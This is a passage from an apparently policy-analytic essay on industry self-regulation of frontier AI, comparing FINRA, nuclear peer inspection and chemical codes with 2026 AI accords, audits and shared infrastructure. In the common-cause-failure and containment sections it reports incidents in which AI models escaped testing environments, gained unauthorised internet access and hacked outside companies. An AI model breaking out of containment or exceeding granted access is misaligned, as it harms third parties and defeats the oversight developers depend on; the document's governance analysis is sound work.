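The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board also has more members from outside the industry than from inside it.

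Compulsory membership matters because it limits a firm's ability to escape a penalty by leaving. Suppose that a company gains *G* by breaking a rule, that the body catches it with probability *p*, and that the fine is *F*. If membership is voluntary, the company can also leave without paying, which costs it the value of membership, *V*. It will pay whichever is less, so the rule deters it only if

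*p* × min(*F*, *V*) > *G*

Suppose releasing a model a month early is worth $200 million to a company, and the body catches half of all violations. To deter the early release, the fine must exceed $400 million. But if membership is worth only $20 million to the company, it will release the model and resign, however large the fine. If the law makes membership compulsory, leaving would mean giving up its whole business.

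The Standards Authority could raise *V* without a law if governments bought AI services only from members or if insurers charged non-members more. Merely raising the fines in its rulebook would achieve nothing.

A public supervisor also gives the punishments a firmer legal basis. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, which was using a fast-track procedure to expel the broker Alpine Securities, probably couldn't do so before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that a private body shouldn't wield that much government power unsupervised. If Congress gave the Standards Authority the power to shut a developer out of the market, Congress would probably have to have an agency supervise it too. A purely private authority wouldn't face this constitutional problem, but its members would be more exposed to antitrust suits if they punished a competitor.

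A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that FINRA examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, despite several warnings.

American electricity companies show how a voluntary scheme can acquire this kind of power, though in their case it took a disaster. For decades they followed reliability rules that their industry council wrote but couldn't enforce. In August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in the US and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of the rules. Congress, which had the voluntary rulebook to start from, responded in 2005 by making such rules mandatory. The industry's body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, still writes them, but a federal commission approves them and violators pay fines.

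### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the US belongs to it.

About every two years INPO sends a team that includes engineers from other operators to each plant, where they watch the staff at work for a couple of weeks and look for weaknesses. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's results at an annual meeting, so a bad rating embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion he probably values most. A bad rating can also cost the company money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

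INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, can't close a plant, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can, and it keeps its own inspectors on site. Both acted on Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators slept on duty. The commission ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was at fault, and the top executives left soon afterwards. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). It shows that peers can add to a regulator's work, because other executives in the industry can bluntly tell a company to replace its leaders, which a regulator may hesitate to do.

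The book's title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. AI developers have some of the same motive, since a disaster at one company would probably bring harsh rules for all. But INPO's early members were mostly regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another to run a reactor. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's containment system would learn valuable information about a direct competitor. AI developers would need inspectors who work permanently for the shared body, with limits on when they could take a job at a member company.

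After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that the offshore drilling industry create a safety body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though it noted that oil companies compete and guard their technology. It also warned against having the American Petroleum Institute run the new body, because that group lobbies for the industry. The companies put their new Center for Offshore Safety there anyway. AI developers would invite the same criticism if they housed inspections in the Frontier Model Forum, most of whose directors work in policy or public affairs.

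Peer inspection can also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the regulator noticing it.

### Promises without penalties

Chemical companies tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. A few years later the main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling emergencies and running plants safely. They assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

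In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members improved faster than non-members. They used the emissions that plants reported each year from 1987 to 1996 to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, because a kilogram of one chemical can do far more harm than a kilogram of another, and compared each plant with the emissions they would expect from a plant of its size in its line of business.

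The members did not improve faster than nonmembers and, if anything, improved more slowly. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than comparable ones beforehand, which suggests that some joined more for the reputation than to improve their practices.

The comparison was observational. Members were bigger and better known than other companies, and non-members may have copied some of the programme's methods, which would hide part of its benefit. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), using a different method, also found no improvement in pollution. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

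The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. They estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion does much of its damage to the company itself, wrecking its equipment and injuring its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The voluntary programme may have helped companies do what was already in their financial interest.

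If the same holds for AI, voluntary rules should work reasonably well against the theft of model weights, since the developer is the main victim. They should work less well against a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people unconnected to the developer.

### Who checks, and who pays the checker?

Any rule needs somebody to find out whether companies follow it. There are four common ways:

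| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company declares that it complies | Responsible Care in its early years | Nobody checks the declaration |
| An outside auditor checks | Company accounts | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Peers inspect | INPO | Inspectors may learn secrets or go easy on one another |
| Officials inspect | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The agency needs money, staff and legal powers |

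A body can combine methods. The US Defense Department has begun to use three to check its suppliers' cybersecurity. Suppliers that handle only basic contract information assess themselves every year. Many that handle sensitive information need an assessment by an accredited outside assessor every three years, and the government's own assessors check the most sensitive programmes. A body of AI developers could similarly let members declare that they follow a documentation standard, and reserve outside inspection for containment and the storage of model weights.

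Accounting shows what can go wrong with paid auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Peer review didn't help. Around that time Deloitte, a rival firm, gave Andersen a clean report after a scheduled review of its quality controls. Each large firm knew that another large firm would review it in turn.

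The best evidence about payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
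2. They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a common pool.
3. They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants then cut their pollution. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the common pool alone. A second team can also remeasure smoke and get a similar number, while two teams testing an AI model for dangerous abilities may reasonably disagree.

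Even so, AI developers could copy most of the design. Each would pay into a fund according to its revenue, and an independent manager would assign the assessors and pay them. Several testing organisations could form a consortium to share secure facilities and staff, so that none depended on one client. They would have to avoid sharing a single test environment, or one fault could again affect every developer. The fund would also have to keep its manager independent, unlike the AI Safety Fund, which the companies now run themselves.

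Assessors also have to know what they are assessing. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose that outside auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need access to information that the company doesn't publish. They define four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited review of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also call for better technical tools for the higher levels, because no auditor could yet provide those levels with confidence.

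### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe one method of testing, so each company can choose its own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which would overlap with the work of the Standards Authority. The Accord's membership is wider than the authority's and includes Meta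 and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the draft order that would have given the authority a public supervisor.

On 3 December Trump's AI task force met the companies and fixed some dates. CNA (2026) lists them from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for controls that monitor models and prevent unexpected access to computer systems |
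| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, though the companies only "will aim" to do this |

Under this timetable, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Under the Accord, the auditor also assesses whether the controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak monitor was running as designed. To judge whether the monitor was good enough, the auditor would need a standard from outside the company.

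The dates still improve on a general promise, because outsiders will be able to see whether each company has named an auditor. The published milestones include no penalty for missing them. In principle, the FTC could bring a case for deceiving customers against a company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord and didn't. The FTC would decide whether to do so, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the task force.

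Austin (2026) warns in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the administration could use the threat of lawsuits against developers that want to slow down. The Accord in effect gives federal approval to the companies' regular meetings, which looks like a soft antitrust waiver, but the government can still threaten to sue over cooperation it dislikes. A self-regulatory body is less useful if its members fear punishment for agreeing on strict rules.

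### The Paris declaration

France brought governments into a similar set of promises on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, including Japan and the UK, and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear on both lists. Stanciuc notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

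In the two commitments most relevant to shared infrastructure, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create "a publicly accessible shared repository". The repository could hold attack-testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. It would resemble OpenHW's repository for processor designs, but the declaration doesn't specify a host, a budget, a date or who would approve changes.

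Developers also promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. The promise to support independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

The declaration goes further than the Accord in one respect, committing signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. A country with a strong standard and an active regulator could use this promise to hold a company to account, but the promise adds very little in a country without them.

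The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so two companies could both comply even if one accepted a risk that the other considered intolerable. BetaKit also said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Companies can easily collect such promises. On 4 December, executives from several developers attended a Buckingham Palace reception for another set of principles, which aren't designed to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

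### Is self-regulation better than waiting?

Austin's main objection to the Standards Authority is that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and the new body is unlikely to get an equivalent overseer. She also objects that private meetings exclude the public, citing a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and officials sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation without solving the problem.

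Many governments share these doubts. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, wants minimum testing standards like those in accounting and certified independent auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Australia's government has gone further. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the government's November plan for a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on developers that don't control risks, report incidents or allow independent evaluation.

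Defenders of self-regulation can reasonably argue that it would start sooner. Australia's plan has no draft bill or start date, and the American order stalled, whereas the Standards Authority might be working within months. The developers also have engineers and computing power that public testers lack. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the Accord's layers of audits should give people more confidence in each company's technology. Voluntary rules needn't rule out law, since the Accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps". FINRA's history supports this, because Congress built its system of supervision around associations that brokers already ran.

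Critics argue that a voluntary body can relieve the pressure for a law. Electricity companies' voluntary rules instead became the basis of one, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme let companies claim progress on pollution that they weren't making. The outcome seems to depend partly on whether outsiders can see failures. A blackout made the failure in electricity obvious, while researchers needed years of work with a federal database to show that Responsible Care hadn't cut emissions.

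A Standards Authority without legal powers could still be worth having if it published which companies had refused a test, missed a reporting deadline or failed an audit. It could also ask each member to deposit, say, $500 million with an independent trustee and let an arbitrator take part of it for a proven violation, so that members could no longer cheaply escape penalties by leaving. Lawyers would have to limit the penalties to violations such as concealing incidents or misleading auditors, because penalizing a company for releasing a model too soon would look like an agreement to restrict output. The founders would probably resist even these limited penalties, but their reaction would be a good indication of how much enforcement they want.

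## Where does member governance fail at frontier scale?

Member governance would be difficult among frontier developers even if they accepted real penalties. There are only about five of them, they differ greatly in size, and they overtake one another every few weeks. Some also buy essential services from companies that would sit beside them on the board. OpenHW has not had to develop its processor cores under these conditions.

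### Free riding

Suppose that a shared component costs $6 million to verify and is worth $2 million to each of five developers. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $4 million, so none will. If all five split the bill, each pays $1.2 million and comes out $0.8 million ahead. But under a permissive licence a company that pays nothing still gets the component, so each would prefer to let the others pay:

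| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.2 million | $0.8 million | – |
| 4 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $2 million | Nothing | $2 million |
| 1 | $6 million | A loss of $4 million | $2 million |

A conditional pledge can solve this. Each developer promises to pay $1.2 million, and the promise binds only if all five sign by a fixed date. One refusal cancels the project, so no company can get it free, and each gains $0.8 million if all sign and nothing otherwise. Signing is also safe, because nobody owes anything if another company drops out.

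The pledge works only if the others would abandon the project when one developer refuses to sign. If four sign and the fifth refuses, the four could drop the pledge, pay $1.5 million each, and still be better off than without the component. A fifth developer that expects this will refuse, and each of the five may hope to be the one that does. They could promise not to start a replacement project, but agreements not to develop something attract antitrust suits. It would be safer to withhold something from companies that don't pay, such as detailed test reports or help from the engineers.

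Requiring all five signatures also gives every developer a veto. A developer that valued the component at only $1 million would refuse to pay $1.2 million, an equal share of the cost. The others could offer it a discount, but then every developer would have a reason to understate what the component was worth to it.

Now suppose that one developer is much larger and the component is worth $8 million to it. It will pay the whole $6 million, and the other four will get the component free. The economist Mancur Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). But the small companies have less control over the work, because the large one hires the engineers and so decides which configurations they verify, which faults they repair first and when the work stops. A charter can limit the large company to one vote, as OpenTitan's does with Google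 on the Technical Committee, but the other members' votes can't get work done if nobody is paid to do it.

OpenSSL shows what can happen when companies rely on shared software but don't fund it. This free software encrypts much of the web's traffic, and by 2014 many of the world's richest companies depended on it. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations, had one full-time developer and was funded mainly by consulting work. That April, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. It had been in released versions for two years. Within weeks, about a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for neglected open-source projects, an amount they could easily have afforded before the flaw was disclosed.

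An attacker took advantage of the same neglect in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems. For years it depended on one unpaid maintainer. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful fixes, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow. The maintainer eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan published versions containing a backdoor into some Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. The damage was small because the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, but Freund had found it by chance. A second, paid maintainer would have made the stranger's help less tempting.

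AI developers increased their funding for open-source security in 2026. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns Google DeepMind, the money came from five companies. Amazon put its new contribution at $2.5 million, a fifth of the total, which is consistent with an equal split, but the announcement doesn't give the other shares. One of the managers of the money hopes to help hundreds of thousands of projects. Split among 100,000 projects, it would come to $125 each. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said grants alone wouldn't solve the problem AI tools are causing by overwhelming maintainers with security reports.

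The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites in June with about 20 companies. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, run a joint team that checks reports of flaws in open-source software and helps repair them. If an important package has no maintainer, the team will maintain it as a last resort. Each member must supply one to ten engineers and pay a fee in one of three tiers, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). Engineers are the scarce resource. Endor Labs, a member that sells security software, claims that developers have patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws from recent months. In its first two months, before its platform opened, Akrites received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates.

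These contributions show that rival AI developers will pay for something everyone can use. But the companies run their own products on this software, and their own models are finding many of the flaws, so they have strong reasons of their own to help. They may contribute less to a component that mainly protects others. The effort is already divided. Chainguard, a founding member of Akrites, had announced its own coalition, Athena, less than two weeks earlier, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites*. Companies that support both may end up paying twice for some of the same work.

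### Common-cause failure

Even if all five developers paid their share, they would depend on the same component and be exposed to its faults. In the 2026 break-ins during Irregular's tests, for example, a setup mistake gave models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta internet access they weren't supposed to have.

The developers learned of the problem late and told the public separately. Google's incidents happened in May, and Constantin reports that Irregular informed the developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and OpenAI and Meta followed within a week (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Google confirmed its incidents only in mid-September. It hadn't thought they warranted public disclosure because they hadn't harmed the affected companies (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing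 environment and hacked three companies*). An outsider reading the first three announcements could have taken them for unrelated accidents.

Constantin argues that one badly configured test environment shows a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four developers separately losing control of their models would show something about what the models can do. That seems right for these cases, but it doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

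Five contractors wouldn't necessarily have been safer than one. Suppose that in any year each contractor has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake that affects all its clients:

- If all five developers use the same contractor, there is a 10% chance that all of their tests fail and a 90% chance that none does.
- If each uses its own contractor, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one test fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

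The expected number of failures is the same, one every two years. The better choice depends on how much harm a single failure does. If one escaped model could cause a catastrophe, developers should mainly want to avoid any failure, which favours one contractor. If the worst outcome is losing every safeguard at once, they should want several. An attacker who defeated a root of trust used in every data centre could threaten all the developers together, so having several contractors matters more for that component than for test environments.

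Diversity is also harder to achieve than it looks. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, probably because the students found the same parts of the problem hard. Five testing firms that recruit from the same small group of experts and use the same open-source tools would probably make some of the same mistakes.

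Organizations that share a component need a coordinated way to repair it. In October 2026 a researcher showed that eight keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that issues certificates verifying websites' identities, were so weak that anyone could work them out. Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours and Mozilla in under three, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Other software that trusts eMudhra will take much longer to fix, because nobody can update it all centrally. But fast central updates are also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A shared body could limit this risk by sending each routine update to one member first and to the others a day later.

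For containment, developers could share the test environment but each place its own barrier between that environment and the internet. If the environment and the barrier each fail 10% of the time, independently, a model gets out 1% of the time. Developers would have to build or buy their barriers separately and test them before every run instead of trusting the contractor's description. The Business Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that the contractor, Irregular, said it was preparing a white paper on best practice for containment. Good advice would help, but it wouldn't replace a second barrier that someone else controls.

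### Speed

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times by about June 2026, and a typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*). Some of those leads were probably within the index's margin of error, but leaders clearly don't last long.

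The table converts the timetables of shared bodies and projects into changes of lead, at one every seven weeks.

| Process | Time | Changes of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for a regular OpenHW committee meeting | 15 days | Less than 1 |
| Akrites, from launch to planned opening | 10 to 14 weeks | 1 to 2 |
| Gap between quarterly committee meetings | 13 weeks | About 2 |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of xv6 | 102 days | About 2 |
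| Verifying the first version of the CV32E40P | Over 9 months | About 6 |
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, from the Forum's announcement | 20 months | About 12 |
| Next version of the CV32E40P | 3½ years | About 26 |

The rapid turnover of leading models hardly matters for some components. A root of trust checks a new model's files exactly as it checked the old one's, so it doesn't need a redesign every seven weeks. Evaluation questions and attack data depend much more on the model. If members spend three months agreeing on a test of hacking ability, the model they had in mind will probably have lost the lead before they finish, and the test may be too easy for its successors.

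Attackers also get better models, so even a slow-changing component needs fast repairs. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds such flaws by itself. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update. September's record of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal load, and Hackaday reports that Microsoft attributes the volume to AI-driven bug hunting. A committee could not discuss each repair individually at that rate.

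Members can deal with this by setting rules slowly and letting engineers act quickly under them, much as OpenHW's committers can repair code without a committee vote. For example, the committee might let any fix for a remotely exploitable fault go out once two engineers from different companies have approved it, and review the fix afterwards. Rules about the models themselves need expiry dates. A threshold set for this spring's models could lapse after six months unless members renewed it, so an outdated rule wouldn't survive just because nobody had put it on the agenda.

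Frequent changes in the lead might make agreement easier. A company that expects to be ahead in March and behind in May has little reason to demand rules that favour whoever is ahead. However, Epoch's index counts models rather than companies, so the same two or three companies could be trading the lead. A developer that never expects to lead would want different rules.

### A few very unequal members

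Each company has one vote on the Frontier Model Forum's board, but the companies aren't independent of one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI. A supplier can have influence beyond its own vote if its customers are reluctant to oppose it.

Suppose a body has five members with one vote each, and changing its charter takes four votes. A member that supplies the others can block any change by influencing one of them, and can pass any change by influencing three. It need not threaten anyone, since a customer waiting for scarce chips may decide on its own to avoid a dispute until they arrive.

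Members with a conflict of interest usually abstain, but this does not work in such a small group. If the Forum's six members at the end of 2025 had to judge a complaint about an Anthropic product, Anthropic and its three investors would abstain. The other two, Meta and OpenAI, would also have to abstain because they compete with Anthropic. The body would therefore need independent directors for such decisions, as FINRA has.

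The host of a shared repository can also lose its independence. Hugging Face had been useful partly because it wasn't a chipmaker, a cloud provider or one of the biggest AI developers. On 3 September 2026, its users learned that Nvidia, whose chips run most AI systems, had agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people use the platform, which holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets.

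A host's principles can change with its plans, even when nobody forces them to. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia about a purchase (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*), although the company had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia only a year earlier and he had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). Lilly adds that the deal still needed to clear regulators.

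Huang, who runs Nvidia, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. There is good reason to believe him, because Nvidia gains from a lively, neutral platform, as Forrester analyst Charlie Dai argues in ITPro's *Nvidia's Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*. Wider use of open models increases demand for computing. But Nvidia could keep all its promises and still favour itself, for example by making sure that models on the platform run fastest on its own hardware, as commenters quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggested. Rival chipmakers test and tune their products through Hugging Face, so they may also worry about what Nvidia can learn from their use of it.

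When SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from the tool, saying it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract. AI developers who stored attack records with a neutral host would be in a worse position if the host were sold, since leaving wouldn't delete the records that the new owner already had.

Hugging Face isn't member-governed, so its users had no vote and its owners were free to sell. A non-profit protects members better because it has no shares to sell, but it can still sell what it runs. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the registry for web addresses ending in .org to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. The sale failed in April 2020 because ICANN, the organisation that oversees domain names, refused consent after widespread protests. The rules of a shared AI body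 should likewise require an outsider's consent before anyone can sell or transfer the repository, its name or its private data. They should also specify who must destroy the private records if the members withdraw.

### Outsiders

A body of American frontier developers would reach only part of the industry. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on its index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If members keep a dangerous ability behind good safeguards, everybody may have access to it a few months later through a model without those safeguards. The lag for a particular ability could be shorter or longer than the average, so members shouldn't count on four months.

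This is a real limit on safeguard classifiers and rules for releasing models, but it matters less for containment and secure hardware. A Chinese developer that copies the members' containment code without paying makes an accident less likely, and an accident anywhere could harm the members. Members should therefore want non-payers to install the component, though they may resent the non-payers' savings. They could publish the code and ask only members to fund it, but that would leave fewer benefits to reserve for paying members.

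Admitting Chinese companies would be more difficult. American trade restrictions generally apply less strictly to published material than to private exchanges, so a public repository is easier to share across borders than a closed database of attacks. The country where the host is incorporated also matters. RISC-V International, which maintains the open instruction set behind OpenHW's cores, moved from the US to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members about trade policy. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian maintainers to comply with sanctions. Other contributors had no vote on the removals, and AI developers would have no more say if a government acted against one of their members.

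Akrites' founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, warns that attackers use AI to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes. The members therefore want to judge their success by how many systems have installed a patch, not by how many patches they have published. Perhaps few flaws are ever used in real attacks. Hackaday reports that Microsoft has fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026, and that by October only 26 Microsoft flaws had been added to the US government's list of those that attackers are known to exploit. But that list can't include attacks that nobody has noticed.

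Akrites relies on secrecy until a repair is ready. Every report starts with the red label of the Traffic Light Protocol, so only the team assigned to the case can read it (The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*). Perron (2026), who directs the response team, said it would normally check a report and prepare a patch before any disclosure, while trying to involve the software's maintainers early. Linux distributors already had a private mailing list for advance warnings, but it gives them only finished repairs to test, according to a message archived by Openwall (2026). Akrites handles flaws from the first report, so its members' engineers may see weaknesses long before other companies do. Restricting each report to a case team limits this advantage, provided that engineers don't tell their employers.

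Jonathan Corbet, who edits a news site for Linux developers, doubts that the secrecy works. If a language model can find a flaw, he argues, the flaw isn't secret, and an embargo may only delay the repair. Someone replied that once people have fixed the easy flaws, access to a frontier model won't be enough to find the rest. Both could be right about different flaws. Before imposing an embargo, the response team could run a few publicly available models on the same code. If the models find the flaw quickly, attackers probably can too, and the team should publish a repair as soon as it has one. Otherwise, keeping the flaw private is more likely to help.

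A shared AI body could vet outsiders, such as a university or a small developer, and let them use its private test questions without a seat on its board. Anthropic already vets outside security teams for access to its models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Anthropic's models to find software flaws, has verified at least 129,000 flaws. Anthropic is now giving more vetted teams access to models with fewer safeguards. In a shared body, an independent person would need to do the vetting, since members might otherwise use security as a pretext for turning away a competitor.
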